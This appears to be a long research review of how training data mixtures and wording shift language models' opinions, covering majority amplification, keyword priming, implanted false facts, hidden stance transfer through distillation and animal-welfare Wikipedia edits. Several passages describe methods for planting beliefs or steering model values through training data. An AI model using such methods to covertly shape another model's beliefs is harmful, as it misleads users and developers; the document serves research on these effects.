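A group's majority answer here is the option its members chose most often. The two groups' majority answers must lie on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, but the groups may disagree only slightly. On many party questions, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans chose each option, and only the most common answer differs.

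### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

Liu and colleagues trained on half of the questions for each pair of groups (the covered questions). They reworded each one in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 training examples for party, 1,950 for education and 1,300 for religion, and kept the original wording for testing. They used the other half, the uncovered questions, only to test whether a shift spreads to questions outside the training data.

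The researchers built eleven training sets for each pair of groups. In each set, a proportion p of the examples has the first group's answer and the rest have the second group's, with p rising from 0 to 1 across the sets in steps of 0.1. For example, when the groups are Democrats and Republicans, p = 0.3 means that 30% of the examples have the answer most Democrats gave and 70% have the answer most Republicans gave. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on these sets.

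Besides SFT and DPO, the experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model samples eight answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. In these experiments, an answer got a reward only if it matched a target, which was the first group's answer with probability p and the second group's otherwise.

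All five training paths began with SFT. One used only SFT, one added DPO, one added GRPO, and two added both, in opposite orders. Every stage before the last used a balanced set, so most models had an agreement score near 0.5 when the last stage began.

### Amplification of the majority

The amplification score compares the agreement score (1 if the model always sides with the first group, 0.5 if it favours neither) with the training data:

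amplification = agreement − p, if p > 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p < 0.5.

After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26 and its amplification score was 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14.

The table averages the score over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures from 0.1 to 0.9. A model would average 0.25 if it always sided with the better represented group, 0 if it reproduced the proportions in the data, and −0.25 if its agreement stayed at 0.5 regardless of the mixture.

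| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups amplified the imbalance. When Liu and colleagues diluted the opinions with five general knowledge questions for every opinion example, amplification after SFT fell only slightly.

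The scores on uncovered questions are negative but still reflect a shift, since they lie well above −0.25. Agreement rose mainly as p, the share of one group's answers, increased from 0.3 to 0.7. Raising p from 0.7 to 1 changed the stance on new questions very little.

For SFT, much of the amplification may come from how the score is calculated. Suppose 60% of the rewordings of every question are paired with the Democratic answer. The SFT loss is smallest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, matching the data. But the agreement score counts only the most probable option, so this model would be counted as choosing the Democratic answer every time and would score 1.

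DPO amplifies the majority through its loss. If a proportion p of the pairs prefers the first group's answer, the average loss is −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), where m is the margin defined earlier. It is smallest when σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1 − p)). Since m is β times the change in log-odds from the reference model, DPO at its minimum multiplies the reference model's odds by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

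With β = 0.1, as in this study, and p = 0.6, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially gave both answers equal probability would then give the majority's answer a probability of 0.98. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the optimal policy for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and concludes that both vastly over-represent the majority. In the experiments in *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO also favored the majority. Reward margins rose for pairs that expressed the majority's preference, while the minority's margins stayed negative and kept falling. But Llama's agreement score after DPO at p = 0.6 was 0.75, well above the theoretical minimum.

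Liu and colleagues checked whether amplification depends on counting only the model's top option. They compared the model's probabilities for all options with each group's full distribution of answers. Amplification fell on all five paths, with the largest drop after SFT, but stayed positive on average. They conclude that counting only the top option isn't the cause.

That conclusion is too strong, because the second score also exaggerates small differences when the groups are close. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options, and a model trained on 60% Democratic answers gives that option a probability of 0.6. The model has only reproduced its training data, but the score puts its agreement at 1 because 0.6 is even further from the Republicans' 45% than the Democrats' 55% is. The set has so many closely divided questions that this effect could explain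 some of the remaining amplification.

GRPO amplified less, especially after DPO. When all eight sampled answers choose the same option, their rewards hardly differ, so the model has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves the model so confident that its samples lack variety.

### Reasoning before the answer

In a second set of runs, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short first-person rationale for the answer in each training example. During GRPO, the models wrote their own rationales.

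Agreement on covered questions then rose roughly in line with p, and the two paths that ended in DPO had negative amplification scores. On uncovered questions, the mixture had less effect than it did without reasoning. The models still learned to favour the group with more examples, but they didn't exaggerate its lead. They were also almost certain of the final option at every mixture, presumably because the written reasoning had already determined it. Since these models were trained on answers that included reasoning, the result doesn't show whether asking an existing model to reason first would have the same effect.

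### Undoing a learned preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether more training could restore balance. They started with eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on all eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT with a mixture between 0.4 and 0.6 brought every model back to 0.5, however strongly it had leaned before. DPO on a balanced set changed the models little. The model trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican when the Democratic answer was the preferred one in 60% of DPO pairs, became neutral at 70%, and leaned Democratic at 80% and above.

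The two loss functions should produce this difference. SFT's loss is lowest when the model's answers match the proportions in the new data, wherever the model begins. DPO multiplies the model's existing odds by a factor that equals 1 at p = 0.5, so those odds don't need to change. If a model is 1,000 times as likely to give one group's answer as the other's, the opposing answers must outnumber the others by 1,000^0.1, or about 2 to 1, to cancel its preference. That is a 67% share, close to what the experiment found. But the learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for DPO, so larger steps may be part of why SFT overwrites more of the model's original preference.

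With GRPO, the same Republican model still leaned Republican even when only Democratic answers earned a reward. GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the model samples it. If none of the eight samples contains a rewarded answer, all eight rewards are zero and the model isn't updated. So a very improbable answer, which produces the largest gradient in SFT, may have no effect in GRPO. Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were generally the hardest to rebalance. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of the 11 starting models for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo did not reach 0.5 at any mixture.

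Reversed preferences were also fragile. In models that DPO had turned from Republican to Democratic, halving the parameter change from that last stage changed 94% of the Democratic answers back to the Republican majority's. The figure was 38% when a second round of SFT had reversed the preference. In models that had favoured Republicans throughout, halving the last change flipped almost no answers. An agreement score therefore doesn't show how easily a model will return to its earlier preference.

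### Opinions or option numbers

The models answered by giving an option's number. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order at test time, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed. Models trained on more Democratic answers then tended to agree less with Democrats, so the models had largely learned which numbers to choose. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the mixture, slightly after SFT and much more on most other paths.

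A habit of choosing high or low numbers could produce some of the shift on uncovered questions. On 67% of the covered religion questions, the evangelical majority's answer has a higher number than the other group's. If the uncovered questions follow a similar pattern, a model that has only learned to choose high numbers will seem to have become more evangelical. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports a related side effect, in which fine-tuning on OpinionQA made a model less accurate on general knowledge questions, possibly because training on answer letters disturbs how a model uses letters elsewhere.

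*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that opinions spread. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues rewrote OpinionQA as ordinary chat questions with free-text replies and trained four models on the most common answers of 13 demographic groups. They then tested the models on questions left out of training by comparing the probabilities of prewritten replies, not option numbers. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the models preferred the target group's answer 29% of the time before training and 41% after DPO, while the rate for other groups' answers fell by about one point. Opinions can also spread across topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on right-leaning text about race changed a model's stance on the economy.

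### Students that never saw an opinion question

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues paired Llama teachers that had followed the same training path but leaned towards opposite groups. Both teachers in each pair answered the same 5,000 questions from one of three sources: WinoGrande (sentence completion), MMLU (general knowledge) or GSM8K (school arithmetic). They then trained a separate copy of a student model on each teacher's answers. The training data contained no opinion questions.

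The students differed in the same direction as their teachers, but only slightly. On covered questions, the paired teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 63 percentage points. The paired students' scores differed by an average of 5.6 points for students based on OLMo-2-1B, 3.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.5 for Qwen3-1.7B. In a single pair, a gap that small amounts to a few survey questions. The evidence for transfer is that the average gap was positive for every training path, task, pair of groups and student model.

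The teachers' habit of choosing certain option numbers can't explain all of this hidden transfer. On WinoGrande, which also has numbered options, paired teachers chose option 1 at rates that differed by up to 65 percentage points, and a student could easily copy that. But the gap also appeared with MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and with GSM8K, which has no options.

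### Contested against uncontested examples

Every question in the study was contested, so the results can't show that contested examples change a model more than uncontested ones. They also provide little evidence about the effect of surprising examples. Before training, the base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so their answers gave no usable measure of which opinions they predicted.

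No published study appears to compare contested and uncontested examples directly. The closest is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people and used the ratings to train models with DPO. Training on every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.039 for training only on answers on which all raters agreed.

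The apparent advantage of contested examples may partly reflect the amount of data. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was probably much smaller. Keeping one randomly chosen rating per answer, which also shrinks the data, reduced the effect to 0.146. Ali and colleagues also counted a rating of 4 against a 5 as disagreement, which is far from two groups taking opposite sides, and they measured toxicity rather than a stance.

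Other experiments show that a model's answers to contested political questions can change even when its training data doesn't concern those questions. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to favour sports teams changed their political answers, but in no clear partisan direction. They became more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that the models had simply learned to express opinions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports substantial shifts on gun policy and economic inequality in models trained on left-coded data about the economy or music.

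A direct test would need to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how unlikely the model finds an answer. A model may assign a lower probability to a dissenting answer on a question where most people agree than to either answer on a closely divided question. A simple comparison could therefore attribute to consensus an effect caused by the answer's low probability.

The experiment could use the whole of OpinionQA, including the questions that Liu and colleagues discarded. Researchers would first teach a base model the answer format on factual questions, then record the probability it gives each opinion. From these they would assemble four training sets of equal size:

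- contested questions with answers the model expects
- contested questions with answers that surprise it
- uncontested questions with answers it expects
- uncontested questions with answers that surprise it

The contested and uncontested sets would need to match in topic, length, number of options and the probability of the target answers before training. Free-text answers would remove the need to match the number of options. The researchers would train a separate model on each set, then measure the change in log-probability on reworded training questions and on the same set of new questions for both models.

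Zhao and colleagues list other properties that could mimic a group effect, such as how much people within a group disagree and how far the most common answer leads the second. They suggest dividing respondents at random into artificial groups, which would be a useful control here. The runs would also need repeating with different random seeds, because in Liu and colleagues' study, changing only the seed typically moved the agreement score by 0.01 to 0.08, enough to hide a modest difference between the sets.

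If contested questions still produced larger shifts when the training answers were equally surprising to the model, meaning it had given them the same starting probability, disagreement between groups would matter in its own right. If the difference disappeared, developers could look for influential examples using the model's probabilities alone, without survey data.

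## Surprising statements inserted during training

When a language model trains on a text containing an unexpected word, that word can spread into unrelated answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts into the training of several models, one text per run. The lower the probability a model gave a text's keyword before training, the more that word's probability rose afterwards in answers where it made no sense. This Google DeepMind study measured the probability of words such as "vermilion" and "haggis", not stance, so it doesn't show whether opinions change in the same way.

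### Twelve keywords

The texts form a data set called Outlandish, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated around 12 keywords in four themes:

- colours: mauve, vermilion, purple
- places: Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada
- jobs: nutritionist, electrician, teacher
- foods: ramen, haggis, spaghetti

Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories. The categories range in strangeness from facts to stories with their words in random order. Those in between include dull stories, exaggerations and falsehoods, such as one about a compass whose needle points to the nearest haggis. Each text ends with the keyword, so everything before it serves as context.

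Sun and colleagues inserted each text during a model's ordinary further training on Alpaca's instructions or on Wikipedia. The Outlandish text replaced one of the eight examples in each minibatch for 20 consecutive steps on Alpaca, or 40 on Wikipedia. The researchers then tested the model and started a fresh run with the next text. They used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version called FLAN, Gemma 2B and Llama 7B.

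### From joy to polluted water

One text starts with a false claim about cold air in hurricanes and ends by naming vermilion as the colour people most often associate with joy. Write k for the keyword, c for the context before it, and t for a test prompt on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after training on the text. The two scores are

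priming = average over t of [P_after(k | t) / P_before(k | t)]

memorization = P_after(k | c) / P_before(k | c).

The memorization score measures how much better the model completes the original sentence. The priming score measures how much more probable the keyword has become in other sentences, where the text gives no reason to use it. For both, a score of 1 means no change. After training on the text about joy, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as often muddy brown but sometimes vermilion.

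Because the priming score averages ratios, one prompt can dominate it. Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 after the prompt about sand and from 0.00001 to 0.00002 after the one about water. The ratios are 1,000 and 2, so the score is 501. A word can also become 100 times as probable and still be too rare for a user to notice. To check whether the increases affected generated text, Sun and colleagues sampled ten-token continuations from PaLM 2 and found that the keyword appeared more often as its probability rose.

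The effect spread mostly within a theme. A text about vermilion affected prompts about countries or jobs much less than prompts about colors, but still had some effect.

### Predicting priming before training

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements available before training, including the text's length, its readability, the loss on the whole text and the probability of the keyword in its context. The keyword's probability correlated most consistently with the logarithm of the priming score. Texts caused very little priming unless that probability was below about one in a thousand. The pattern held in Gemma, Llama, FLAN and both sizes of PaLM 2.

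Rare words could produce such a correlation, since a word that starts with a tiny probability in every context can become more likely by a larger factor. However, the correlation also appeared in separate plots for individual keywords, which control for this. For example, all 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test prompts, so the starting probabilities in the priming score are the same for each text and only the context differs.

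The loss on the whole text adds up the surprise of every token, not only the keyword. Suppose a text has 60 tokens with an average loss of 3, for a total of 180. If the keyword's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, but the total rises by less than 3%. A few odd names earlier in the text could add as much without making the keyword any less expected. Whole-text loss may be a poor guide even where surprise matters, which could help explain why Paulo and colleagues found that it predicted so little among examples of wrong advice.

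To use the better predictor, a researcher has to know which word to look at. Outlandish made this easy because its keywords were chosen in advance. An ordinary newspaper column has no marked keyword, and its most improbable word may have nothing to do with its argument.

Rare examples produce larger gradients, as in the ten-answer example, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the initial gradient on a keyword is nearly as large at a probability of 0.1 as at 0.001. However, the less probable keyword's probability has further to rise, and its gradient stays large for more steps.

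Sun and colleagues considered a related explanation, that memorizing a surprising text requires a larger change to the model, which then spills over into other answers. They compared memorization and priming scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts whose memorization score rose more also showed more priming, as the explanation requires, but this was not true in Llama or Gemma. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM 2 although they share an architecture, so the link between memorization and priming seems to depend on a model's earlier training. The researchers regard the mechanism as unknown.

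### Three presentations, or one prompt

In further runs on PaLM 2, the Outlandish text appeared once every K minibatches, with K between 1 and 50. The relation between keyword probability and priming held across this range. With K at 20, the relation was already clear after three presentations, even though the text made up only one in every 160 training examples.

Three presentations is very few, but Sun and colleagues also used small minibatches, to save computation. In a batch of eight, one text contributes about an eighth of the update each time it appears. Developers often train with much larger batches, in which a single text has less weight, so the number three may not apply to them.

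They also inserted two texts on different themes at once. Each caused about as much priming as it did alone, and keyword probability still predicted the amount. The experiment tested only pairs, so it provides little evidence about a corpus with thousands of competing odd claims.

The relation between keyword probability and priming was much weaker when the researchers put each story in the prompt instead of training the model on it, though it was still somewhat visible for a few keywords, such as "electrician". They introduced each story as strange but true and followed it with the usual test prompts. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also compared prompting with training, for political opinions. Five training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt moved its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but only a fraction as far. A developer who tests examples in a prompt before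 training on them may therefore learn which way the model's answers will move but underestimate how far.

### Stepping stones and ignore-k

If a low keyword probability causes priming, raising that probability should reduce the priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with "stepping-stone" rewrites, which keep the claim but lead up to the keyword. One Outlandish text cites a friend's book for the claim that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewrite first contrasts the claim with the usual yellow, then says the banana is "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". After "red-orange", "vermilion" is a fairly natural word to come next.

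For each keyword, the researchers used stepping stones to rewrite the four texts that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still memorized the original statement. Some decline was likely anyway, because texts selected for extreme scores tend to score lower when measured again. But plain paraphrases and texts that spelled out the claim's consequences reduced priming less than stepping stones did, which makes it more likely that the keyword's probability is a cause of priming.

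The rewrite may also cause other words to spread instead. "Red-orange" is now surprising in some of the way "vermilion" was before. The priming score counts only the keyword, so a model that started describing sand as red-orange would still score low. The 75% reduction therefore applies only to the keyword's spread, and Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms.

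The second method, ignore-k, changes the parameter update rather than the text. After the 20 training steps, the researchers reset the 8% of parameters that had changed most to their values from before those steps. This cut the median priming score by 96% in PaLM 2, and by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

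The researchers discovered ignore-k by accident. Earlier work had found that the largest updates account for most of what a model learns from a task. Keeping only the top 15% of updates preserved memorization, but it also preserved priming. When they kept the next 15% instead, priming fell. Resetting only the top 4% had a mild effect. They have no explanation for why the largest updates should matter more for priming than for memorization.

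Either method might help a developer who wants a model to learn a fact without repeating it everywhere. But developers often want values to generalize. For example, a developer who trains a model on a few hundred honest answers wants it to be honest in other situations too. Nobody has tested whether ignore-k would also remove that kind of generalization.

### Repeating a claim and believing it

A model that describes sand as vermilion hasn't necessarily come to believe anything about joy. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied belief more directly in *Believe It or Not*, and surprise seemed to have the opposite effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, one at a time, using 40,000 generated documents per fact and an equal amount of ordinary web text. The facts ranged from minor ones, such as a golfer turning down a contract, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse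 cube law.

They then tested whether the model used the fact in practical tasks, defended it in a debate and represented it internally like a true statement. For instance, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven. More surprising facts were harder to implant. The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answers on multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6). Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and belief in the absurd facts kept growing with more. Even then, belief was brittle, as the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that asserted it.

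These results are compatible with those from Outlandish because the two studies measure different things. Slocum and colleagues relate a fact's starting probability to how much the model believes it after training, not to how much the belief changed. As with DPO, an equal push in log-odds can leave an improbable answer improbable. But it also produces a larger ratio, as when training adds 3 to the log-odds of two claims:

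| | Improbable claim | Evenly balanced claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Probability after | 0.020 | 0.953 |
| Ratio | 20 | 1.9 |
| Increase | 0.019 | 0.453 |

Whether surprise "helps" therefore depends on which row a researcher reports. The scale can't explain the Outlandish result, because the starting probabilities in the test prompts were equal, but it could explain part of the r² of 0.6.

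Slocum and colleagues also found something like priming, which they call salience. Models trained only on the generated documents brought up the implanted fact where it didn't belong, for instance by mentioning a drug for the nerve disease ALS in advice on careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in web text reduced this, as did starting every generated document with a fixed tag and leaving the tag out of the loss, which taught the model to bring up the fact mainly after that tag. Neither measure weakened the models' belief in the fact much, so a model can firmly hold a false belief without constantly mentioning it.

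*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study with Outlandish, measured how long the inserted statements last. Facts that conflicted with common knowledge persisted for tens of thousands of further training steps. The statements that lasted longest were more surprising than those consistent with what the model knew, but less surprising than random text.

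The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three false facts and used their internal activations to estimate the probability they assigned to related statements. One false fact was the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and a related statement was that school science curricula had changed. Probabilities that started low rose most, with an average rank correlation of −0.67 between starting probability and change.

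That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Training on false facts also pulled the estimates for plainly true and plainly false statements towards the middle. Such a pull raises low values and lowers high ones, so it could produce the correlation by itself. In the larger model, the related statements became slightly less credible on average for two of the three facts, although belief in the facts rose. Unrelated control statements showed no similar trend, which suggests that the pull is not the whole explanation, but 20 related statements per fact are too few to settle whether it is.

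### From colours to opinions

A stance doesn't depend on one rare word, and unusual wording can express a common opinion, as when someone calls a tax "iniquitous". A test on opinions would need to measure the total probability of all the ways to express a position, or at least use a fixed set of answers like those in OpinionQA.

There is no evidence yet that the threshold of one in a thousand applies to stances. If it did, training on the minority's answer in most ordinary disagreements would cause little priming, because a model that has learned from a divided public may already give that answer a probability of 0.2 or more. Only opinions that the model had almost ruled out would spread widely.

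Training on text that contains nothing outlandish can change a model's opinions on topics the text doesn't cover. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used 50 to 200 examples per data set, most of them in measured, factually defensible prose. Training GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers about economics moved its views on criminal justice and the environment to the right, and left-leaning answers to the same questions moved them to the left. The researchers didn't record how probable either set of answers was under GPT-4.1 before training.

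Part of the effect may be a general loss of caution. On prompts that invite hard-left views, GPT-4.1 scored 0.11 for extremity before training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on left-leaning economics raised the score to 0.37, and training on right-leaning economics also raised it, to 0.31. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples that are statistical outliers can also weaken a model's safety training.

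In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values. They trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from the perspective of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or lovable. On a questionnaire written by clinicians, the models chose replies that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even in parts about coping or memory rather than immediate reactions. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were also three to six times as likely as those trained on "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

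Keyword priming is unlikely to explain the spread, because words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the training replies. How much the models learned from the text doesn't explain it either. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways, and the loss on held-out examples fell by similar amounts, but the shifts differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 for another person's thoughts, 13.8 for entries in a thought record and 11.2 for examples on a therapy worksheet. In Qwen3-8B, the worksheet version had the largest fall in loss and the smallest spread.

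The study didn't test surprise before training as a predictor, and the drop in loss is a different measure. Still, if identical sentences can spread twice as far in one format as in another, a score based only on how improbable their words are will miss much of the difference. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) also found that format matters, though its two kinds of data differed in content as well. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations changed a model's behaviour on a separate gender-bias task, with weaker effects on questions further from politics. Documents that presented claims about factory farming or the gig economy as facts changed the model's sentiment in response to direct questions about those subjects, but not its behaviour in other tasks.

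## Animal-welfare writing: Wikipedia edits and choice of words

Animal-welfare campaigners publish a great deal of text, and developers train language models on much of it. Two linked studies from 2026 examined the effect. Brazilek and colleagues traced how 125 Wikipedia edits influenced a model's ability to predict text, but did not measure its stance. Brazilek and Dunn varied the wording of short passages about animals and did measure stance.

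The researchers have a stake in the results. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), whose mission, according to its *Who We Are*, is to ensure that AI systems "reflect compassion for all sentient beings". Gnauck, a co-author of the Wikipedia study, belongs to Pro-Animal Wikipedians, the volunteer group that made the edits. Both papers state the authors' affiliations. Brazilek and Dunn have also published their passages, test items and code, so others can check the work.

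### 125 edits and 170 questions

Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced material about the treatment of animals to existing articles. These include the articles on McDonald's, the politician Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank, according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. Brazilek and colleagues wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a supermarket's animal welfare policy is. Another 90 questions were about other aspects of the same companies, people and organizations, such as how many stores the supermarket has.

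They began with TrackStar, which compares the gradients of passages and questions. They looked for articles with both an edit on animal welfare and a passage of similar length on something else, such as the company's history, and found 36 pairs in 31 articles. They then used TrackStar with Llama 3.1 8B to rank all 72 passages for each question. The edits made up 68% of the top five passages for questions about animal welfare and 52% for the general questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

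The top five for a welfare question therefore contained 3.4 edits on average, compared with 2.5 by chance. Each pair comes from one article, so the company's fame can't explain the difference, but shared words might. A passage about a supermarket's eggs has more in common with a question about its animal welfare policy than a passage about its founding does, so a keyword search might also have ranked it higher. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with keyword search when they introduced it, but Brazilek and colleagues report no such comparison.

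To score a passage, TrackStar computes the gradient that the passage would produce in the finished model, whether or not the model ever trained on it. So the 68% is evidence that the edits and the questions push the parameters in similar directions, but it doesn't show that the edits had already changed Llama 3.1.

### All of the top ten

MAGIC traces influence through an actual training run, so for this test the researchers trained a model themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They repeated the analysis with five random seeds, each of which ordered the passages differently. With every seed, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the edits. For general questions, four to six of the top ten came from the edits.

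Ten passages drawn at random from this set would all be edits only about once in 1,250 draws, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The edits' topic is a more plausible one. A random Wikipedia passage might be about a battleship or a football season, and almost any text about hens or pigs would help a model predict questions about animal welfare more than that would. An industry statement defending battery cages might have ranked just as high as the advocates' edits.

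Brazilek and colleagues avoided using earlier versions of the same articles as controls because the shared names and topics would have weakened the contrast. But testing whether the advocates' framing had any effect of its own requires a control on the same topic. The researchers suggest using text about animal welfare by other writers as such a control in future work.

The behaviour the paper measures is the model's loss on the questions, which doesn't involve a stance either. A question such as "Restaurant F animal welfare" (the paper hides the names) contains no opinion, and a passage can lower the loss on it just by making the words "animal welfare" more predictable after a restaurant's name.

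The paper also claims that the edits had no effect on unrelated questions, which is slightly too strong. The gap in average influence between edits and controls was 6 to 30 times smaller on general questions than on welfare questions, but still statistically significant with four of the five seeds. Some effect is expected, since the edits are about the companies in the questions and the random passages mostly aren't.

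### Concrete, dated commitments

A few edits ranked in the top ten with several of the five seeds. A passage about a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages, and a campaign group's complaint that progress was slow, ranked there with four seeds. Two other passages did so with three seeds. One described a supermarket's commitment on cage-free eggs for 2027, and the other described activists who criticized a development bank for financing intensive farming. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position didn't consistently rank near the top. The researchers conclude that the influential edits share concrete, dated detail about who promised what, by which year, and who complained.

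This conclusion comes from reading the passages at the top of the list. Brazilek and colleagues report no count of such details across all 118 edits and no control for length, although the low-ranking position statements were also brief. The pattern fits the idea that surprising examples have more effect, because a model can seldom predict a date or the name of a campaign group. But the paper doesn't give the model's loss on each edit before training, so readers can't check whether the influential edits were surprising to the model.

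### Lower perplexity on the edits

As an ablation, the researchers also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B only on the edits and another only on the random passages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Perplexity on the edits | Perplexity on the random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
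| Trained on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's main figure, a 32% reduction, compares 8.4 with 12.4. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the reduction is 29%. The abstract calls the test text "held-out", but the method section describes training and testing on the same 118 edits, so part of the reduction probably comes from memorizing those passages. Training on almost any text makes a model better at predicting that text, and training on the random passages produced a similar result on those passages.

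### Half the data, or one part in 70 million

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models, since their developers train on Wikipedia. They estimate that the effect in those models is only two to five times weaker than in their experiment, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times.

The estimate compares the sizes of pretraining corpora, but the experiment measured the effect of fine-tuning, a short final round of training in which the edits were half of the passages. If each edit has 200 tokens and counts nine times (the researchers' allowance for weighting and repetition), the 118 edits would be about one part in 70 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Their influence need not shrink in exact proportion to that share, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to shrink by a factor of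 only two to five.

The researchers also point out that news reports and press releases repeat the facts in the edits. This repetition would help a model learn that a supermarket broke its promise on eggs, but if a dozen other documents report the broken promise, removing the Wikipedia passage may have no effect. Google DeepMind found similar redundancy in its SFT data.

### Ten features of wording

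Brazilek and Dunn asked how the wording of a text affects what a model learns from it. They built 1,000 pairs of passages, 100 for each of ten features, with each passage about 140 characters long. The passages in a pair describe the same situation, but only one has the feature. In one pair for certainty, the passage with the feature begins "Sensors have conclusively confirmed the presence of a trapped animal", and the other begins "Preliminary sensor data suggests the possible presence of an animal". Both then give the same grid coordinate in a ventilation shaft.

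For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with it and another on the 100 without it. They did this with five random seeds on two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, an open model about seven times as large. That made 200 training runs.

They then scored every trained model on 50 test items, each a choice between a pro-animal answer and an alternative that uses nearly the same words. On octopus farms, for example, both answers acknowledge that octopuses are sentient and that farming harms them. The pro-animal answer concludes that "farming them is unethical and inhumane", while the alternative concludes that consumer demand makes it "ethically defensible enough".

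The table gives the preference score after training on passages with the feature, minus the score after training on passages without it. A positive number means the model preferred the pro-animal answers more strongly after training on passages with the feature.

| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (confident claims, not tentative ones) | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty", "moral duty") | +0.174 | +0.073 |
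| Emotion words ("trembling", "frightened") | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims ("impressive", "admirable") | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative (a sequence of events) | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm, not mild | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| The present moment, not years ago | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person, not third | +0.003 | no significant effect |
| Concrete sensory description | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging ("possibly", "appears to be") | −0.142 | −0.095 |

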